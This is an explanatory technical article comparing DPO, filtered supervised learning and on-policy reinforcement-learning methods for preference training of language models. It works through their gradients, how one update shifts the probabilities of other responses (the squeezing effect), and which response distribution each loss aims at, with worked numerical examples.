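# Learning from preferred and rejected responses: DPO, filtered supervised learning and on-policy training compared

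## How do DPO, filtered supervised learning and on-policy training differ?

Preference training happens late in a language model's development. A model that has learned to continue text can write both good and bad answers, and developers use judgements about which answers are better to make the good ones more frequent. Usually, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one.

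Filtered supervised learning discards the worse responses and uses next-token training on only those that are preferred, correct or highly scored. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses both responses in a pair and trains the model to favour the better one over the worse. On-policy training uses new responses that the model writes as it learns, rather than a fixed set. A checking program or a second model scores them, and the scores guide the next update.

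These methods differ in where the responses come from and, separately, in whether the update pushes down the probability of any response. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on both and calls the downward push a negative gradient. Every DPO update contains a term that lowers the probability of the rejected response, while filtered supervised learning has no such term. The two are often grouped together because DPO is offline, meaning that it uses responses collected before training began.

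### Policies, preference pairs and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Viewed as a distribution over responses, the model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny, the formulas use their logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$ and a log-probability of about −139. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest, and all the methods below add or subtract multiples of such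 gradients.

In a preference pair, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a dataset with 112,000 training samples. A user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The preferred response suggests telling her how much the user enjoys and appreciates her cooking, while the rejected one asks whether the user has thought of making their interactions more harmonious. The rejected response is vague rather than harmful, and the label doesn't record how much worse it is.

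To get from labels to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward response is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. Real raters can violate this assumption. For example, if a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce those preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines how DPO is limited when the assumption fails.

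A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and fit the resulting network so that $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ is high across the labelled pairs. The fit is never perfect. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained agreed with the human label on 75.48% of validation pairs, compared with 68% for the alternative they tested.

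Maximising an imperfect reward without restraint would exploit its errors, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, by averaging $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto single high-reward answers.

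### One update for all the methods

For one preference pair, the change in the parameters is proportional to

$$c_1\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \;-\; c_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ at or above zero. The first term is the positive gradient, the second the negative gradient. Supervised learning on preferred responses has $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$ for every pair, at every moment of training.

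Reward-weighted regression gives each response a weight that grows with its reward, commonly $\exp(r/\beta)$, instead of keeping some responses and discarding the rest. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2 and 0, the weights are 7.4 and 1, so training still pushes up the probability of the worse response, but less strongly. Like filtered supervised learning, the method has no negative term, because the weights are non-negative.

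This feature goes back to the method's origin in robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robot arms to learn to follow a path without a prior model of their mechanics. They built on Dayan and Hinton's 1997 framework, which treats rewards as probabilities. Probabilities cannot be negative, so Peters and Schaal first transform the rewards to make them non-negative. Their algorithm then alternates between turning the transformed rewards into weights that sum to one and fitting the policy to the sampled actions by weighted maximum likelihood. A simulated arm with three joints needed about two hours of real-time training. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) points out that the 2007 work considered only immediate rewards, where one action earns one score. This is hardly a restriction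 for language models, since a whole response scored once at the end can be treated as a single action.

With more than two responses to a prompt, each response $y_i$ gets its own coefficient $c_i$. A positive coefficient raises the response's log-probability, and a negative one lowers it. The term "negative gradient" refers to this negative coefficient. A response with a coefficient of zero can still lose probability as a side effect when others gain, since all the probabilities sum to one.

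### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reach the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, writes out the algebra in full. It begins by dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging it:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) + \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

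$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. It does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

On its own this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human label that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the labels. For one pair the loss is

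$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin: how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model did. A step that lowers the loss moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

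The reference model stays fixed, so $\nabla_\theta m$ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's. In DPO, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are therefore the same number, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Without the constant factor $\beta$, each pair's weight is $\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.12 for a pair whose margin has grown to 20 and rises to 0.88 for a pair whose margin has dropped to −20. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. If the reference model found the rejected response far more likely than the preferred one, the margin can be well above zero while the policy still finds the rejected response more likely.

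Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without the weight, keeping $c_1$ and $c_2$ constant, and found that it could make the language model degenerate. This is unsurprising, because a log-probability has no lower limit and a constant downward push can keep lowering it indefinitely. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, though it never quite reaches zero.

The weight does reach zero in IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation), a variant introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$, where $m$ is the margin and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Its gradient again has equal coefficients, proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2\tau} - m$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weight falls linearly to zero at a margin of 5, and beyond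 that training reduces the margin.

DPO solves the same problem as reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning only under certain conditions. The original argument requires the Bradley-Terry model to fit the preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum even when the model does not fit, as long as the reward-model loss has a minimum at finite rewards. No such minimum exists when raters always prefer one response to another, because the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats the equivalence as dependent on an implicit assumption.

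Developers still adopted DPO. Its loss takes a few lines of code and needs only log-probabilities from two models, the one being trained and a reference model. Developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training. Lambert's list of models that used DPO or a variant starts with Zephyr-β in October 2023 and includes Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

### Methods that sample from the current policy

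Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) in April 2023. It samples several responses per prompt from the current model, fine-tunes the model on the highest-reward response to each prompt, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. They sampled new responses in each cycle because a fixed dataset would have to contain whatever the best policy might write, and there are far too many possible responses for that.

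*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST. As *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) summarises it, a Grow step samples a large dataset from the current policy, then one or more Improve steps filter that dataset by score and fine-tune on what is left. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the procedure and derived it from expectation-maximisation, a two-step scheme that Peters and Schaal had already used for robot arms.

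REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, samples a response from the current policy, subtracts a baseline such as the average reward of the batch from its reward, and takes one gradient step with the result as the coefficient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation) takes several steps on each batch, clips the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling so that stale responses cannot move the policy too far, and gets its baseline from a critic, an additional network that predicts rewards. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation) drops the critic: it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

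When rewards are never negative, these reinforcement learning methods get their negative gradient from the baseline. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no baseline, a single REINFORCE step is the same as a step of supervised learning on the correct samples, because the wrong ones have a coefficient of 0. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline gives every below-average response a negative coefficient. Rewards of +1 and −1 give wrong responses a negative coefficient even without a baseline, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE with such rewards as fine-tuning on the correct responses combined with unlearning of the wrong ones.

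Their experiments on mathematics problems used four responses per prompt, so the differences are easy to tabulate. The coefficients below follow from their formulas, before any clipping.

| Method | One of four correct | All four wrong | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, correct responses only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no update | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| REINFORCE, rewards ±1, no baseline | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
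| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | no update | no update |

GRPO increases the probability of a rare correct answer more strongly than the other two methods do, and its coefficients always sum to zero. Of the three, only REINFORCE in this form trains on prompts with no correct response, where all it can do is lower the probability of the incorrect ones.

### The two axes together

Tajwar and colleagues classified training methods because published results conflicted. In some experiments on-policy reinforcement learning worked better, while in others offline contrastive or plain supervised training was good enough. Their classification covers all the methods below except GRPO, which is classified here using Xiong and colleagues' description. Offline best-of-N, the only method not yet introduced, scores N responses per prompt from a fixed collection and fine-tunes the model once on the highest-scoring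 ones.

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | supervised learning on preferred responses; offline best-of-N | DPO; IPO |
| **On-policy sampling** | RAFT; ReST | REINFORCE; PPO; GRPO |

The methods in the lower row are on-policy to different degrees. Only strict REINFORCE makes exactly one update per sample. The others reuse a batch for several updates, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Off-policy data is any data from another policy or an older copy of the same one, and offline training is the extreme case of using it.

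DPO's place in the table also depends on how developers use it. In the original recipe, the pairs come from the reference model, so they are samples from the current policy at the first step but become less representative of it as training proceeds. Other pipelines use pairs generated by models other than the one being trained. By Lambert's account, both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Developers can also run DPO in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest checkpoint and labeling them each time. This iterative DPO belongs in the lower right cell, although it uses the same loss.

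When PPO uses a reward model, it samples new responses but scores them with a network trained on the same fixed set of preference pairs that DPO would have used, so on-policy sampling does not necessarily add new human judgement. Tajwar and colleagues therefore count such training as offline reinforcement learning with a learned model. Mathematics is different because a program can check each new answer against the known solution.

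PPO differs from supervised learning on preferred responses in both its sampling and its use of a negative gradient, so comparing the two cannot show which property made the difference. Comparing DPO with supervised learning on the same pairs, or GRPO with RAFT, comes closer to isolating the negative gradient, while comparing RAFT with offline best-of-N varies the sampling. DPO also adds a reference model and a weight that changes during training, and GRPO rescales its rewards, so a careful experiment has to control for those differences as well.

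## What does one training step do to the probabilities of responses?

A training step that raises or lowers the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Whether each of the others rises or falls depends on the direction of the step and on the probabilities before it.

Suppose first that only a few responses exist and that each has its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

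$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log \pi(y) = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising $z_k$ by a small amount raises the last term by $\pi(k)$ times that amount, so

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi(y) & \text{if } k = y \\ -\pi(k) & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

A positive step of size $s$ on response $y$ adds $s(1-\pi(y))$ to the logit of $y$ and subtracts $s\,\pi(k)$ from the logit of every other response $k$. A negative step reverses these signs, so the most likely of the other responses gets the largest increase in its logit.

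The absolute values of these derivatives add up to $2(1-\pi(y))$, as *GAW-PO* (2026) points out for single tokens. This sum is near 0 for a response that the model is nearly certain to give and near its maximum of 2 for a very improbable one. The gradient therefore shrinks as training raises a response's probability and grows toward its maximum size as training lowers it. In the second case, only the coefficient multiplying the gradient, such as DPO's shrinking weight, can limit the update.

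### Four responses, one step

Responses A, B, C and D start with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. C is the preferred response, D is the rejected one, and the step size is 1. The last column gives the change in $\log \pi(\mathrm{C}) - \log \pi(\mathrm{D})$, which is the DPO margin if the starting probabilities come from the reference model.

| Step | A | B | C (preferred) | D (rejected) | Margin |
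|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Positive step on C | 0.403 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.058 | 0.95 |
| Negative step on D | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 1.05 |
| Both at once | 0.526 | 0.219 | 0.238 | 0.016 | 2.00 |

The positive step triples the probability of C, with most of the increase coming from A. The probability of the rejected response, D, also rises slightly, because its logit falls by only 0.05 while A's falls by 0.60. Supervised learning on preferred responses can therefore make a bad response more likely for a while.

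The negative step on D lowers D's probability as intended, but C also loses more than a quarter of its probability. A gains 0.108, which is more than D's entire starting probability of 0.05. About two thirds of A's gain comes from B and C.

Measured by the margin, the two steps are almost equally good, and the negative one is slightly better. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it would be lower after the negative step, which reduced the probability of the preferred response, than after the other step, which tripled it.

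The difference grows when the steps are repeated. After five positive steps on C, with the probabilities recomputed each time, C has a probability of 0.83. After five negative steps on D, A has a probability of 0.98 and C has 0.004. A positive gradient specifies which response should gain probability, whereas a negative gradient specifies only which should lose it, and the model's current probabilities determine which responses gain. This does no harm if A is a good answer, but if A is a mediocre answer that the model already favors, the negative gradient makes the model favor it more.

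When both steps happen at once with equal coefficients, their changes to A's logit cancel exactly, and so do their changes to B's. C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and A remains 2.4 times as likely as B. With independent logits, such a combined step always raises the probability of the preferred response. DPO can lower that probability in practice, so the cause must be something that a table of independent logits leaves out.

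### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used the term "squeezing effect" for the shift of probability towards the most likely response. They analysed a classifier with fixed features and a trainable last layer. For a single input, its logits change just as in the example above, with a step size equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector.

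They prove that a negative step in this setting lowers the probability of the suppressed class and raises that of the most likely other class. They describe the remaining effects as trends, without proof. Likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the suppressed class was already improbable.

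For small steps, a short calculation shows where these trends come from. A negative step of size $s$ on $y$ changes the log-probability of any other response $k$ by approximately

$$s\Big[\pi(k) + \pi(y) - \sum_j \pi(j)^2\Big]$$

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is 0.25 for four equally likely responses, 1 when a single response has all the probability, and 0.435 in the example. When the step suppresses D, another response gains probability only if its current probability exceeds 0.385, and only A's does. This threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated and when the suppressed response is less likely.

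Suppressing A, the most likely response, instead raises the probability of every other response. This holds for any small negative step on the most likely response, because the sum of the squared probabilities can never exceed the largest probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.454, 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059.

Ren and Sutherland ran the same comparison with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, suppressing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution in which only classes 5 to 11 were likely. Suppressing class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and barely changed the others. Suppressing class 42, whose probability was about $10^{-5}$, greatly raised the probability of class 11 and greatly lowered the probabilities of all other classes, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger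 with 1,000 classes, though they suspect that a larger effective step size contributed. Language models typically choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the effect with three classes. They trained a classifier on class 0 for ten epochs (passes through the data), then switched to negative steps on class 1. Class 2 was not a target in either phase, yet it lost probability along with class 1, and only class 0 gained. They explain that positive steps shrink the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, while negative steps widen it, in both cases fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most. They also use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because the first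 describes where the probability goes and the second describes a fall in the preferred response's probability.

### From independent logits to a network

A language model computes a logit for each possible next token, not for a whole response, and these logits depend on the prompt and the tokens written so far. Suppose the preferred response is "Take it with food" and the rejected response is "Take it before bed", and count each word as one token. At the first two words, the contexts and tokens are identical, so DPO's positive and negative gradients cancel. At the third word, the context is still the same but the tokens differ, so the update raises the logit of "with" and lowers that of "before", like the combined step on C and D.

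After that the contexts differ. Following "Take it before", the update lowers the probability of "bed", and no positive gradient in that context raises a replacement. The lost probability goes mostly to the token that was already most likely there. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward and downward pushes cancel where the contexts match, and argue that squeezing dominates where they don't. They left a full analysis of how the two pushes interact to later work.

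The second difference is that all contexts share the same parameters, so a step on one response shifts the logits of others directly. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. With coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, the two log-probabilities change at the rates

$$c_1\|g^+\|^2 - c_2\langle g^+, g^-\rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_1\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - c_2\|g^-\|^2$$

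which is the form that *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. In supervised learning $c_2$ is zero, and a positive inner product means that the rejected response rises along with the preferred one. In DPO the same overlap works against the preferred response, and a large enough overlap causes likelihood displacement.

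Ren and Sutherland's decomposition extends this to any response that one might want to watch. For a single prediction, training on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$ changes the log-probabilities at another input $x_o$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Reading from right to left, $\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at the training example. For supervised learning it is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the target, which is the softmax rule with its sign flipped. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, carries that push from one input to the other. It multiplies the logits' parameter gradients at the two inputs, so it is large when the network treats them as similar. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting logit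 changes into changes in log-probability and takes care of the normalisation. The four-response example is the special case in which $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix.

For whole responses, the context includes the tokens written so far, and the effects add up over all token positions in the training response. DPO subtracts the product for the rejected response from the product for the preferred response.

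A classifier of handwritten digits illustrates the effect of $\mathcal{K}$. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of a 4 and also for images of a 9, because the network responds to the two digits similarly. Over many steps, the classifier starts to assign extra probability to "9" for images of a 4.

The decomposition is exact only for one small step, and $\mathcal{K}$ itself changes during training. To reason about whole training runs, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. They checked this directly for the digits, where the ranking of influences stayed steady even as their sizes changed a lot. For language models, calculating the matrix takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, and the evidence there is less direct. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics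 of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren later applied the same framework to GRPO and likened it to the analysis of forces in mechanics.

### What happens to responses outside the training pair

To test the analysis, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs, drawn from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of responses outside the pairs, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, good answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences, and the preferred response with its words shuffled.

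Supervised learning raised the probability of the preferred response throughout training. The probabilities of the rejected response, the paraphrases and even the unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then fell. Ren and Sutherland attribute the early rise to similarity, since all of these are ordinary English and $\mathcal{K}$ transfers part of the increase to them. As the model learns the preferred response, $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks and this effect fades, while the constraint that probabilities sum to one continues to lower the probability of everything else. The shuffled words, which resemble nothing in the training data, became less likely from the start.

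For a given question, the preferred answers to *other* training questions kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland propose this as a cause of some hallucinations after fine-tuning, where a model answers one question with phrases or facts learned for another. The measured probabilities fit the proposal, but they don't show how often such answers appear in generated text.

Under DPO, similarity again predicted the order of the responses. The probability of the rejected response fell faster than the probabilities of its paraphrases, and paraphrases of the preferred response fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. But nearly all the tracked responses became less likely, including the preferred response after an initial rise. Similarity to the rejected response seemed too weak to explain declines on this scale.

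Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability by summing the log-probabilities of the model's top token at each position of the preferred response. Over eight epochs of DPO, this sum rose from −113 to −63. Supervised learning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from −130 to −90. During DPO, the model grew much more certain of its first choice at each position. The sum doesn't show what the model would write on its own, because the context at every position came from the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, but they did not test that link separately.

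### Why suppressing an improbable response does most harm

When a training step pushes down a response that is already improbable, the response has almost no probability left to lose, yet the gradient on its logits is near its maximum. The step must therefore mostly change the probabilities of other responses. This often happens in DPO, because its pairs may come from people or other models, and both responses may be unlikely under the trained policy from the start.

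DPO's shrinking weight does not always prevent this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the decomposition to models that process images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the weight often does not reduce the gradient enough.

Ren and Sutherland varied the length of supervised training before DPO and found that responses lost probability faster during DPO when the supervised training had been longer. This fits the theory, but longer supervised training both concentrates the distribution and makes rejected responses less likely, so we cannot tell from this result which of the two matters.

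Ren and Sutherland tested this more directly by raising the starting probability of the rejected responses. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both responses of every pair, then ran ordinary DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO as a result. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on preferred responses only, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

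The result did not carry over well to a smaller model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured average changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M. Ordinary DPO lowered unrelated responses by 27.55 and produced a margin of 14.45. Fine-tuning on both responses first reduced this drop to 20.27 but also cut the margin to 8.86, so unrelated responses fell slightly more per unit of margin. Preferred responses fell by about 12 either way. Fine-tuning may raise the rejected response only temporarily, since DPO then pushes it down again.

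Their own method weakens the negative gradient when the geometric mean of a rejected response's token probabilities falls to around 10% or less. With this method, unrelated responses lost only 1.42 at a margin of 8.48. This is better evidence that the harm comes from pushing down responses that are already improbable, although the method also keeps the positive gradient strong for longer, which may explain part of the improvement.

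Responses sampled from the current policy usually have high probability under it, which Ren and Sutherland see as one reason why squeezing is less severe in on-policy training. But the softmax rule still applies. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves for reinforcement learning that a negative update raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. In the four-response example, suppressing A raised the probability of every other response, but B's rose by 45% and D's by only 19%. The logit of a very improbable alternative rises by almost nothing. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that negative updates therefore do little to bring such an alternative back, which can reduce the policy's entropy over time.

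The harm this does depends on how good the model's likeliest choice is. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the opening parts of correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and compared its predictions with the solution's next token. The model's first choice matched that token 83.84% of the time, and its top eight choices included it 97.47% of the time. Wang and colleagues count the remaining 16% of first choices as valid steps lost. This is probably too pessimistic, because a different token may begin another correct solution.

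## Which distribution of responses does each method aim at?

With unlimited data, long enough training and a policy that could represent any distribution, each method would reach the minimum of its loss. Real training has limited data and stops early, but the minima show which distribution each method aims at when it learns from a preference dataset.

### The optimum of each loss

Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for the distribution of rejected ones. Filtered supervised learning minimises

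$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log \pi(y)] = H(\pi_w) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy of the preferred responses, $H(\pi_w)$, does not depend on the policy, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi_w$. Training starts from the reference model, but this optimum does not depend on it, and enough training on preferred responses would remove its influence. In RAFT, $\pi_w$ changes with the policy because each round filters new samples from the policy.

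Reward-weighted regression trains on responses drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and weights each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so its optimum is proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. When $\mu$ is the reference model, this is $\pi^*$, the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. A method with no negative gradient can therefore have the same optimum as PPO, but it needs far more samples to reach it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a handful of samples can determine the result.

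*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the objective of KL-penalised reinforcement learning is strictly concave. The optimum is therefore unique, and every response that the reference model could write keeps a non-zero probability. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on very few responses. The guarantee is weak, because the factor of 22,000 applies here too and a non-zero probability can be one in a million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same highest-reward response is optimal.

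Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive DPO's optimum without the Bradley-Terry model. They assume instead that the preferred and the rejected response in each pair are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, but comparing two responses at a time is quicker. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$, and let $h(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. Pairs that prefer $a$ to $b$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the opposite pairs with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Together they contribute

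$$-\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)\log\sigma\big(h(a)-h(b)\big) \;-\; \pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)\log\sigma\big(h(b)-h(a)\big)$$

to the loss. This is smallest when the odds that the policy implies match the odds in the data:

$$e^{h(a)-h(b)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Setting $h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$ plus a constant meets this condition for all pairs at once, and so minimises the whole loss. Solving for the policy gives

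$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula requires every response to have nonzero probability under both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. These two probabilities matter only through their ratio, so a response that is rare among the preferred ones still gains if it is even rarer among the rejected ones.

### Three responses: good, fair and poor

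Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one good, one fair and one poor. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The preference pairs come from weaker writers. The preferred responses follow $\pi_w = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$ and the rejected ones follow $\pi_l = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. Both rows for reward-weighted regression use $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
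|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Supervised learning on preferred responses | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reward-weighted regression on all responses in the pairs, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Reward-weighted regression on reference samples, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Imitation halves the probability of the good response, even though it trains only on preferred responses, because those are worse on average than what the model already writes. DPO multiplies the reference probabilities by the ratios 3, 1.25 and 0.4, which gives 1.8, 0.375 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum gives the first response a probability of 0.81. At β = 0.5, DPO squares the ratios before multiplying.

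Unlike imitation, DPO also uses the rejected responses. Half of the preferred responses are fair, but so are 40% of the rejected ones, so fair responses are frequent among the preferred ones more because they are common in this dataset than because people prefer them. DPO divides how often a kind of response appears among the preferred responses by how often it appears among the rejected ones. This largely removes the effect of how often the writers produced each kind, so a model trained with DPO can give better responses than the preferred ones in its data.

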